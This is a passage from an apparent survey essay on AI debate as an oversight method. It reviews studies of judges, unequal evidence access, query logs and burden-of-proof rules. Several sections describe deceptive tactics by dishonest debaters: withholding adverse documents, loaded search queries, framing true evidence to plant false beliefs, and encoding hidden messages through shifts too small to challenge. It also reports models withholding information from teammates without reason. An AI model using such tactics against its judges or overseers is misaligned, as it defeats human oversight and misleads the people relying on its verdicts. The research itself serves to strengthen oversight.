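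InfoDelphi may have avoided this problem because it requires every agent to write out its reasons and passes them to all the others. The agents in the hidden-profile tasks did not know that their information differed. When Li, Naito and Shirado gave the agents a more structured way to communicate, the results improved substantially. An operator who gives debaters different evidence therefore also needs a rule that gets them to share it.

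Some models withhold information even when they know that someone needs it. In the experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents were told to maximise the group's success. They could request facts from one another and lost nothing by supplying them. Some of the eight models still refused requests or delayed answering them, although they gained nothing by it. Debaters who lose by sharing would have much more reason to withhold information.

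### Cooperation against competition

If competition makes agents hide what they know, an operator might ask them to cooperate instead. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to try this. When agents aim to win, they can settle into strategies in which their messages carry no information about the answer. But agents that aim for consensus drop disagreements that would have helped the judge. The paper proposes that agents add new, truthful information to support their own positions and concede the points their opponents get right. On three tasks that involved finding errors in a model's response, this procedure beat both competitive and consensus-seeking debate.

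*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with collaboration on very hard exam questions. Two different models answered each question independently, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, each model looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. Two small models served as judges, and the table shows how often they chose the correct answer.

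| Pair of models | Judge alone | Two separate opinions | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

These pairs are a reasonable test of Young's argument because each consists of separately trained models that know different things. The differences did not make debate effective, and judges did better when they read two separate opinions instead.

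Collaboration beat debate by 21.3 percentage points for one pair of models and by only 4.3 for the other. For GPT-4o and Claude, two separate opinions beat both collaboration and debate. Always following the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than any of the procedures. When Jiang and colleagues varied the judge's ability for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, collaboration led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by about 3 points with stronger ones.

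Collaboration also leaves the judge little to do. The two models nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. With GPT-4o and Claude, that answer was wrong about 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues call these cases agreement traps.

They assume that the models follow their instructions, and write that a dishonest model would threaten debate and collaboration similarly. But collaboration may well be more vulnerable. A dishonest model would need to persuade only its partner, and then nobody would object to the false answer. In a debate, the honest side has to keep objecting, so the judge at least learns that there is a dispute.

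### Dividing evidence between opponents

In a contest, each debater will volunteer any private fact that helps its side. This is an advantage over the hidden-profile groups, whose members often did not know which of their facts mattered. However, a debater may not volunteer facts that hurt its side.

Suppose ten documents would each help the honest debater, and an operator deals them at random between the two sides. On average, five go to the dishonest debater, who has an incentive to withhold them. If both debaters could read all ten, the honest one could use them all. If half are shared and the operator deals the rest at random, as in InfoDelphi, the honest debater has 7.5 on average. Cooperating agents do not lose evidence this way, because whoever receives a document has no reason to hide it.

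The dishonest debater can also lie about the documents that only it has read. In the Monad example, such a debater could have claimed that the Coinbase page showed $1.9 billion. Authentication would stop that lie, but it would not reveal a document that the debater withheld.

An operator could keep some of the benefit of different sources by separating the search from the argument. Two agents would search different collections, or use different tools, before learning which answer they must defend, so neither would know which documents were worth hiding. Each would then share everything it found, and both would argue from the combined evidence. This method requires sharing the documents, so it cannot help when only one debater may lawfully read them.

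## The case that the judge's own checking matters most

Equal access and authentic evidence protect a debate only if the judge checks the evidence. A debater may read every document, catch its opponent in a lie and quote the sentence that disproves it, but the judge may still skim the quotation and believe the lie. Every other safeguard takes effect through the judge's verdict, so there is a good case for first improving how the judge checks evidence.

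The earlier example of 200 debates shows how much can depend on the judge. If the opponent exposes 80% of false tool reports and the judge recognises every exposure, the chance that an unrefuted report is true rises to 83%. If the judge recognises only half of the exposures, it still believes 60 false reports along with 100 true ones, so only 63% of the reports it believes are true. Better tools for the opponent would help little, because even if it exposed every false report, that figure would rise only to 67%.

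### Judges who verify and judges who summarise

The main evidence that the judge's own checking matters most comes from Elasky and colleagues, who had weaker models judge stronger ones on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A proposer wrote an answer, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, then labelled the answer right or wrong. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

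The table gives debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers. The last three columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate | Checked, one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
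| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, reducing the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was also the better classifier, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the last two pairings, the judge mostly summarised what it had read.

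The judge checked successfully in one programming problem, which was to build a tree, a branching network with a root, from *n* nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to *s*. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2*n* − 1, because the root's subtree contains all *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The judge worked out this limit for itself, tried three nodes with a sum of three, saw that the minimum was five, and rejected the program.

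Elasky and colleagues also describe a failure in which the critic was just as helpful. The proposer's program gave a wrong answer when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge made a table of checks with a row for zero, but in that row it listed a special rule that the program did not contain. It then rejected the critic's objection with high confidence. An operator who glanced at the table would have thought the judge had verified the claim.

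These results support the view less strongly than they first appear to. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the judge's checking from that of the critic's quality. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge copied the critic. In a later analysis, the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.47 where the critic was wrong and 0.88 where the critic was right. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the judge probably followed the critic more than its checks suggest. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked far less once a critic took part, yet their scores hardly changed.

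### One critique or several rounds

Removing every speech after the critic's first made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant did not raise consultancy to debate's level on the programming problems, so the benefit came from having an independent critic and not just from more computation. Elasky and colleagues suggest a shorter procedure with an answer, one critique and a verdict.

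That may be enough for a single verdict but not for training. When Kenton and colleagues made their judge weaker still, the model they were training learned to fool it sooner, and an extra round of debate made up for the judge's weakness. Elasky and colleagues did no training and acknowledge that later speeches might help in that setting.

A more serious objection is that their critic chose its own side and could agree with the proposer. When it made mistakes, it mostly endorsed wrong answers instead of inventing faults in right ones, so it was more like a second evaluator than an opponent. A debater rewarded for winning would attack right answers too, and a judge who verifies every objection would have to check all of those attacks. The experiment shows that judges can use honest criticism, but it hardly tests whether they can withstand dishonest criticism.

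An operator who does not know the answer cannot assign an honest side and a dishonest one, and *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* argues that letting both debaters propose the same answer is the best option for realistic use. But this does not settle how to reward them, and a critic's tendency to invent faults depends on its reward.

### How a few checks can do harm

A judge who checks claims can also become less accurate. The debates about fictional worlds mentioned earlier tested judges who could make only a few checks. The experimenter used an AI model to write page-long descriptions of three invented continents and 106 questions about them, each with a true answer and a plausible false one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's.

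Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both able to read the description, debated each question three times, for 318 debates in all. Each debate had three rounds. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. The judge could not read the description, but it could pick out claims from the debate and ask another model whether the description supported them. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

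| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge got about 6 of the 318 debates wrong with no queries and about 30 wrong with two. It made no mistakes with 20 queries, but the experimenter ran only 39 debates at that setting. At its error rate with no queries, it would probably have made no more than one mistake in 39 debates, so this does not show that 20 queries are better than none.

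About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began when the checking model marked a true, or roughly true, statement by the honest debater as false. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the right reply was "not addressed". The checking model answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

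The smaller judge usually erred in the opposite direction. In about 80% of its new errors, it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that the whole argument was sound.

A judge who gave each result its proper weight would not lose accuracy on average by checking claims, since it could disregard an uninformative result. The harm comes from giving one result too much weight. Suppose the arguments have left a judge 98% sure that Alice is the honest debater. Suppose also that 5% of an honest debater's claims fail a check, because of loose wording and checking errors, compared with 30% of a dishonest debater's. If one of Alice's claims fails, the odds in her favour drop from 49:1 to about 8:1, so there is still an 89% chance that she is honest. A judge who treats the failure as decisive would abandon a verdict that is probably correct.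 A pass should count for even less. It multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, since 95% of an honest debater's claims pass and so do 70% of a dishonest debater's.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger. The dishonest debater was so unconvincing to the larger judge that checks could help only a little, and a better checking model would have prevented many of the errors. But the smaller judge's mistake would be easy to exploit when only one debater has access. That debater can fill its case with accurate details from a document and put one false claim among them. Because its opponent can't read the document, it can only guess which claim the judge should check.

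### People who check and become surer

People can misuse their own research in a similar way. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also had a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer.

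GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer without reading it. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many participants took finding no contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote that nothing had specifically disputed the answer, so the only possible conclusion was that the AI was correct.

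Experts examined the lists of points for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot answered factual questions better than either people or the chatbot did alone. Conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns compared with 5.6, though this may be because harder questions lead to longer conversations. The researchers suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise trusted the chatbot, a strategy that requires no real checking and stops working as the questions get harder.

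Neither experiment included a proper debate. An opponent with search could have shown participants the legal exception or medical fact they failed to find.

### People and AI models as judges

Whether the judge is human or AI may matter as much as how carefully it checks. Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges using 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 AI ones across several procedures. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, and arranged for about half the human judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no privileged access to the right answers, then argued over each pair.

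The table compares the people who judged a debate individually with AI judges to whom the researchers gave no particular belief.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

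The only statistically significant changes were the improvements by people and GPT-5.2 and the decline by Gemma. People improved the most, but every AI judge except Gemma was far more accurate than people both before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues think most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, which left debate little to add. The study is therefore stronger evidence that debate helps judges who lack information than that people are better judges.

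The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a general belief that was true in half the cases, which lowered their initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no significant difference to the other three large models. This suggests that some models can correct a mistaken belief, though they may only have dropped an instruction that conflicted with what they knew.

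*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gives a more favourable picture of AI judges. After debates about COVID-19, GPT-4o without special instructions was right 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the 70.1% for people. AI judges that played human characters, known to the debaters, reached 78.5%. The best choice of judge seems to depend on the subject and the instructions. Neither study tested which kind of judge would notice if one debater had better sources.

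Combining verdicts from several judges improved accuracy more for humans than for models. When Carro and colleagues pooled human verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Similar voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI panels. Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. This drop came mainly from panels in which two of the three judges were told to hold the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

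People were also right more often when they were confident. When they judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of their verdicts were right. Of the verdicts they held with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. An operator could save expensive checks for cases where the judge remains unsure.

Improving a single judge takes more than telling it to be careful. Elasky and colleagues found that instructions encouraging scepticism made one judge reject many more right answers without catching many more wrong ones. With simpler instructions, the judge did better after consultancy, and debate's advantage in that pairing shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. Training may work better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* analyses judges' mistakes and suggests that better training for human judges would make debate more accurate. *quantilized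 debate and consultancy in image environments 2* recommends training AI judges on exactly the quantity the procedure should produce.

### Giving the judge the tools

If an operator can't trust either debater to report a tool's output, they might give the tool to the judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges that gather evidence before deciding. Such a judge can run a program to see whether it works or look up an unfamiliar medical guideline, which a judge that reads only what others submit cannot do. However, when the survey compared published judges of this kind on common tests, the gains were uneven.

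*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven they can be. Its judges were models that had to decide whether a long recording of someone using a computer satisfied a written request. In one recording, the person completed a logo design but drew a pentagon where the request specified a triangle. Each model judged the recordings either by reading all the screenshots and actions at once or by using tools to choose what to inspect. The table gives results for two models on the 528 hardest cases. The overall score is the average of the other two columns, so guessing would give 50%.

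| Judge | Overall | Successful recordings accepted | Faulty recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading everything at once | 68.6% | 56.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, reading everything at once | 77.6% | 93.8% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 70.4% | 75.3% | 65.4% |

With tools, GPT-5.5 got better at both catching faulty recordings and accepting good ones. Qwen caught a few more faulty recordings but rejected far more good ones, a little like the judge that turned against an honest debater after a misleading check. Of the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested with and without tools, four scored higher with them and four lower.

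The two conditions differed in tools and also in how the software around the model gave it screenshots and kept track of earlier ones, so the results do not isolate the effect of choosing what to inspect. The judges also reviewed a single recording with no debaters, and nobody was trying to steer them towards the harmless parts, as a dishonest side would in a debate.

A judge with tools could be most useful to an opponent without them. In the earlier medical trial example, the opponent could ask the judge to rerun the program with the dropped patients included. This would check more than software that repeats the original run, because the opponent can choose a new test.

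### Why access may still come first

Those who put access first reply that a judge able to check everything would not need a debate. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about training. They used mathematics problems with known answers to measure their judge's errors, but a developer with such answers would simply train on them. Debate is for work that the judge cannot check in full, such as a twelve-hour research project or a large collection of documents. The judge can make only a few checks, and the debaters' job is to direct them to the right places. In the example of the social science paper, an opponent with no access to the cited papers left the judge to open them all itself.

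The results of Elasky and colleagues support this reply as much as they support the case for the judge. Debate helped only where the critic knew better than the judge whether the answer was right, and an access gap can easily remove that advantage. The critic of the tree program could read the code. If it had seen only a report that the program passed its tests, it could not have found the faulty condition, and even a diligent judge would have had no specific objection to check. Elasky and colleagues advise measuring the critic's advantage and the judge's checking on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on debate. An operator whose debaters have unequal access should run this test with the critic's access limited as it will be in use.

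The opening calculation also gives a different result when the opponent has little access. Suppose the opponent exposes only 10% of false reports and the judge recognises half of those exposures. When the judge believes a report, the report is then true 51% of the time. Training the judge to recognise every exposure would raise this figure only to 53%, while giving the opponent enough access to expose 80% of false reports would raise it to 63%, even if the judge did not improve.

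## Whether genuine evidence can still mislead

A judge can verify that every piece of evidence is genuine and still reach the wrong verdict, because a debater chose what to show. The debater may have left out evidence against its position, arranged true facts to suggest a false conclusion, or quoted a real page that is wrong. Quote matching and citation rules don't catch any of these problems, so they can replace equal access only if the judge, or an opponent who can't open the source, has some other way to notice them.

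### Twenty documents

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage omission can do. The judge starts with even odds between two answers. Each of 20 independent documents favours the true answer with probability 0.7. A search finds all 20, and 14 favour the true answer while 6 favour the false one. The dishonest debater shows the judge only the 6.

Each document multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, in favour of the answer it supports. A judge who thinks the six documents are the whole record reaches odds of (7/3)<sup>6</sup>, about 161 to 1, for the false answer. In the full record, those six cancel out six of the fourteen that support the true answer, leaving eight, so the odds are (7/3)<sup>8</sup>, about 878 to 1, for the true answer.

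If the judge also has a log showing that the search returned 20 results, the judge can infer that the 14 hidden results are adverse, because the debater wanted to show everything that helped it and had room to do so. The odds return to 878 to 1 for the true answer, although neither the judge nor the opponent has read any of the 14.

If a debater finds *N* documents and shows all *k* that favour its answer, the odds for that answer are (7/3)<sup>2*k* − *N*</sup>. The table applies this formula to six exhibits.

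| Documents found | Odds after six favourable exhibits |
|---|---|
| 6 | 161:1 for the debater's answer |
| 8 | 30:1 for |
| 10 | 5:1 for |
| 12 | Even |
| 14 | 5:1 against |
| 20 | 878:1 against |

Without a log, the judge has to guess how many documents the search found. If it thinks 6 and 20 are equally likely, six favourable exhibits leave odds of about 1.6 to 1 against the debater. This judge avoids being badly misled, but loses nearly all the information in the documents. It would also treat an honest debater unfairly if the search had found just six documents, all favourable.

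Hiding search results makes a false answer much easier to support. If documents are plentiful, a dishonest debater needs to read an average of only 20 to find six that help it, so it can present a 161-to-1 case in almost any debate. If a log shows every result, the debater must instead find six more documents that help it than documents that hurt it. The chance that it does so, however long it searches, is (3/7)<sup>6</sup>, or 1 in 161.

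### Why silence can be an admission

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more than the customers and can hide facts but not lie. A debater whose evidence is authenticated is in the same position.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Customers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows how many are inside. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. He gains nothing by being vague, so he may as well state the number.

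Grossman asked whether the law must require sellers to disclose facts or need only ban lying. Under his assumptions, a ban on lying is enough, even when the market has only one seller, who will never see his customers again. If the argument carried over to debate, an operator who authenticated every exhibit would not also need disclosure rules or shared access.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with a fixed number of facts about his product. He can always reveal all of them, so he will never accept a worse impression than the full facts would give. Buyers who understand his motives are right on average, so if no product is underrated, none can be overrated either. Salesmen can't gain by hiding facts because these buyers assume that anything withheld is bad news.

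The argument requires that disclosure puts little burden on the party and that the audience knows what the party wants. Both usually hold in a debate. Most importantly, the audience must also know what evidence the party could have. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying a case where nobody can verify how many facts the salesman knows, but does not do so.

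Grossman's customers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a judge may not know whether a debater with a private search tool has searched at all. If the debater presents no evidence, it may have found unfavorable evidence, found nothing, or never looked. The judge may not even know what to ask for. *Strategic Argumentation* gives the example of a patient who does not know which factors matter in choosing a treatment and relies on a doctor who may profit from one of the options.

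A party that can search repeatedly has more evidence to hide. *Persuasion and Pricing* (Eső and Wallace, 2016) models a buyer and a seller who can repeatedly acquire and disclose verifiable evidence about a good's value. Each discloses the evidence that helps its own side and conceals what helps the other.

### Limits on how much a debater can show

Even a judge who knows how many documents a debater found may be unable to infer what the hidden ones contain. In a second version of his model, Milgrom supposes that the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no more favourable than the least favourable fact shown.

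Most debates limit exhibits in some way. The human debaters described earlier could quote only 250 characters per turn. In the 20-document example, a limit of six exhibits would invalidate the inference from the log, because a debater with 14 favourable documents would also show six. The judge would learn only that at least six documents support the false answer, which gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 in its favour. If the opponent had access and showed six documents for the true answer, the odds would be even, because the judge could not tell a record of 14 to 6 from one of 6 to 14.

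A limit on exhibits therefore needs to come with a count of how many results favour each answer. Each debater could state this count, and the judge or the opponent could check it by opening a few results at random. The sampling protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues handles this kind of claim well, provided that somebody other than the debater can open the documents.

### What competition adds

Unlike Grossman's seller, a debater has an opponent who wants the judge to see whatever the debater hides. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that such competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and what the parties want, because scepticism alone can then draw out the evidence. Competition does not generally make up for a lack of sophistication or knowledge, but it can reduce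 or even remove the need for them if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica say this result requires that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Debate seems to meet this condition because one side's win is the other's loss, but the party that wants the truth known must also be able to reveal it. In the 20-document example, the honest debater wants the judge to see the 14 hidden documents but cannot open them. Competition would work if only the honest debater had the search tool, but an operator cannot arrange this without knowing the answer.

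Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, make the same point about lawsuits. If both sides are known to have all the evidence, and submitting it is cheap, whichever side it favours will produce it. This no longer follows when the parties may lack some of the evidence or be unequally informed. A party can then hide facts that hurt its case, because the court cannot tell whether it is concealing them or doesn't know them.

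### Who should bear the burden of proof

A judge that can't tell why evidence is missing must still decide which side the gap should count against. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) models an arbitrator who relies on what two interested parties submit. The arbitrator can verify the submissions but not how much each party knows, so a silent party may have nothing to submit, and treating silence as concealment no longer forces full disclosure. Shin still derives a simple decision rule that includes the quality of each side's information, and shows how the arbitrator should adjust the rule when that quality changes.

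A simplified calculation gives the direction of the adjustment. Suppose one document settles the question, and the judge starts with even odds. The better-equipped debater finds the document with probability *u*, and the other debater finds it with a lower probability *v*. Each shows the document if it helps their side and hides it otherwise. If neither shows it, the side it favours must have failed to find it. The odds against the better-equipped side are therefore (1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*), which is greater than 1 because *v* is less than *u*.

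| Better-equipped side finds it | Other side finds it | Odds against the better-equipped side if neither shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Even |
| 90% | 50% | 5:1 |
| 90% | 10% | 9:1 |
| 99% | 10% | 90:1 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8:1 |

Silence counts heavily against a debater who would almost certainly have found the document, as in Grossman's argument, but much less against one whose search often fails.

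In this example, putting a heavier burden of proof on the better-equipped side can reduce errors as much as giving both sides equal access. One side finds the document 90% of the time and the other finds it 10% of the time. A judge who tosses a coin when neither side shows it is wrong in 25% of debates on average. If the judge rules against the better-equipped side in those cases, the error rate falls to 5%. The error rate would also be 5% if both sides had a 90% chance of finding the document and the judge tossed a coin when neither showed it.

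The heavier burden shifts all the unfair losses to the better-equipped side, though. That side loses 10% of the debates it deserves to win, whereas with equal access each side loses 5%. The rule also depends on the judge knowing how good the search tool is. If the tool finds the document only half the time, the better-equipped side loses half of the debates it deserves to win, and a dishonest opponent without the tool could win many debates by saying nothing.

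Courts face the same trade-off. Demougin and Fluet discuss a patient who sues a physician and can probably obtain only basic evidence. If the physician offers no evidence in response, a court that understands both sides' incentives may presume negligence. But the court's reading of silence can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it presumes negligence. If physicians expect to lose by staying silent, those with good evidence will produce it, so silence becomes a sign of negligence. Silence means little when a physician expects the patient's evidence to fail anyway, because the physician then has no reason to pay to answer it.

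An operator should therefore announce the burden before the debate begins. Demougin and Fluet also consider a more active judge, who tells the parties during the case how the ruling will go unless someone produces more evidence. A debate judge could easily do this, for example by telling a debater who has quoted one line of a report that it will rule against them unless it sees the rest of the page.

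Two other models support shifting the burden. In a preliminary draft, Pesendorfer (2006) analyses two advocates who pay to provide information to a voter, and finds that the best burden of proof favours the advocate with higher costs. Making information more expensive for the low-cost advocate also benefits the voter. In the main version, both advocates know the same things, so the model fits unequal search budgets better than a file that only one side can open.

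Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an adversarial procedure, in which two opposing parties make their cases, with one in which the arbitrator investigates alone. The adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one of them and learn from what that party fails to show. This is a reason to keep both debaters even when the judge has good tools of its own.

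### Query logs and their weaknesses

A heavier burden works best when the judge knows what a debater has looked for. As with other tool results, the operator could log every query, its results and the pages the debater opened in a record the debater cannot change. Opponents could then see where the debater had looked, even if the documents were confidential.

A log can support two rules. The operator can publish it and let the judge draw conclusions from what a debater did not show. Or the operator can require debaters to disclose adverse results themselves, which gives the judge more to read but lets each debater decide what counts as adverse.

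In the 20-document example, every document favoured one answer or the other, but real searches also return many irrelevant pages. If the 14 hidden results were irrelevant, the correct odds would still be 161 to 1 for the debater's answer, and a judge who assumed they were adverse would be badly wrong. Somebody therefore has to check a few of them. If a debater says all 14 are irrelevant when seven favour the other answer, a neutral system that opens three at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the seven. Opening three documents reveals little of a private file, though perhaps still more than its owner can allow.

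Debaters can also word their searches to avoid unfavourable evidence. A search for "patients who recovered after taking the drug" will find recoveries whether or not the drug works. Suppose such a query returns a favourable page 80% of the time when the debater's answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Each favourable page then multiplies the odds that the debater is right by only 4/3, and six of them give odds of about 5.6 to 1. A judge who sees that all six results were favourable but doesn't see the query would still put the odds at 161 to 1. The log therefore has to include the exact wording of every query.

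An opponent without search can contest a loaded query, because it only needs to read the query to do so. It could also propose a neutral query for the operator's software to run. This would give the opponent a little access to search, but far less than a search tool of its own.

Other methods of evasion do not appear in the log. The model may have learned in training which websites support its side and search only those. Someone may have tried searches before the debate and given the debater only the queries that returned favorable results. An operator can prevent the second by recording preparation as well as the debate, but cannot record what the model learned in training.

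Requiring debaters to disclose adverse results may also discourage them from searching, as the disclosure rule for a shared pool would. The judge can treat a short or narrow search as weak evidence, but a dishonest debater may prefer presenting a weak case to disclosing damaging results.

Another possible remedy comes from Grossman's second model, in which buyers can't verify a product's quality but a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown. Rational buyers suspect a seller who offers less than full coverage. A debater could agree to lose if a later audit found it had hidden adverse results, and the judge could distrust a debater that refused. This would work better in training, where the developer can change a reward after the debate, than in a single urgent decision.

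### Framing true evidence

A debater can show everything the rules require and still influence the judge's conclusions through emphasis, order and wording, and the harm may not be visible in the verdict.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater proves it. But the debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it selects evidence of danger that also suggests poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms an opinion about what caused the damage, which nobody debated.

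The influence is possible because a question can have many correct answers, or many sound arguments for the same answer. In another example, an algorithm has to find any marked entry in a long list. Every marked entry is a correct answer, but a debater can send a hidden message by tending to choose from the first half of the list in one case and the second half in another.

Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically for a debate protocol designed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. One debater reports the probability of each step in a computation, and the other may challenge a report that looks wrong. A debater with a hidden message shifts every report up or down by a small amount Δ. The trade-off they derive has two parts:

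- If Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), where *d* is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself outputs "yes".
- Over *T* steps, the information the judge receives about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until it reaches a fixed share of the message.

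The shifts can therefore add up to a large total even when each is too small to challenge. In the paper's least sensitive case, *d* is 150, so Δ must be below 1/2,400. At that size, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps, far more than any debate in ordinary language would take. But a debater who chooses between whole arguments has much more freedom than one who can only adjust probabilities.

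Holland and colleagues prove these results but do not test them on AI models. They measure how much information reaches the judge, but not whether the judge notices it or forms a false belief.

Their proposed defence lets the opponent challenge a consistent bias across a window of *W* steps, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. A debater that shifts its reports by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more then wins with probability at most 1/150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time. Catching shifts as small as 1/(16*d*) requires a window of 256 steps, and a longer window means more work for the judge. The opponent also needs access to the same oracle, because it must estimate each probability itself.

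Experiments provide evidence that true statements can create false beliefs, at least in AI models. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, built a system that selected and arranged true social media posts about real events, such as the 2014 Sydney siege, to suggest a rumour. They showed the posts to AI agents that were supposed to analyse the news impartially. On average, the eight proprietary models adopted the rumour 74.4% of the time and the six open-weight models 70.6%. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Asking two of the models to reason step by step made them slightly more likely to accept the rumour.

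Hu and colleagues passed the agents' conclusions to an AI judge that could also read the original posts, but it still accepted more than half of the rumours. The judge had received several mistaken analyses, each with a confident explanation.

These rates probably overstate the danger in a debate. The rumours included unverified stories as well as false ones, the models are now old, and nobody was arguing the other side. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about people, because all those misled were AI agents. The attack became less effective when it used a large number of posts, which favours fuller disclosure. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop partly to contradictions among the posts.

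An opponent without access can contest this kind of framing better than it can contest omission. If two genuine exhibits appear side by side to suggest that one event caused another, the opponent can point out, using only the exhibits and the argument, that neither exhibit contains that claim. It can also suggest another explanation and ask which exhibit rules it out. But if the misleading impression comes from omitting a date or the paragraph before the quotation, the opponent has to see the source.

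### Genuine pages that are wrong

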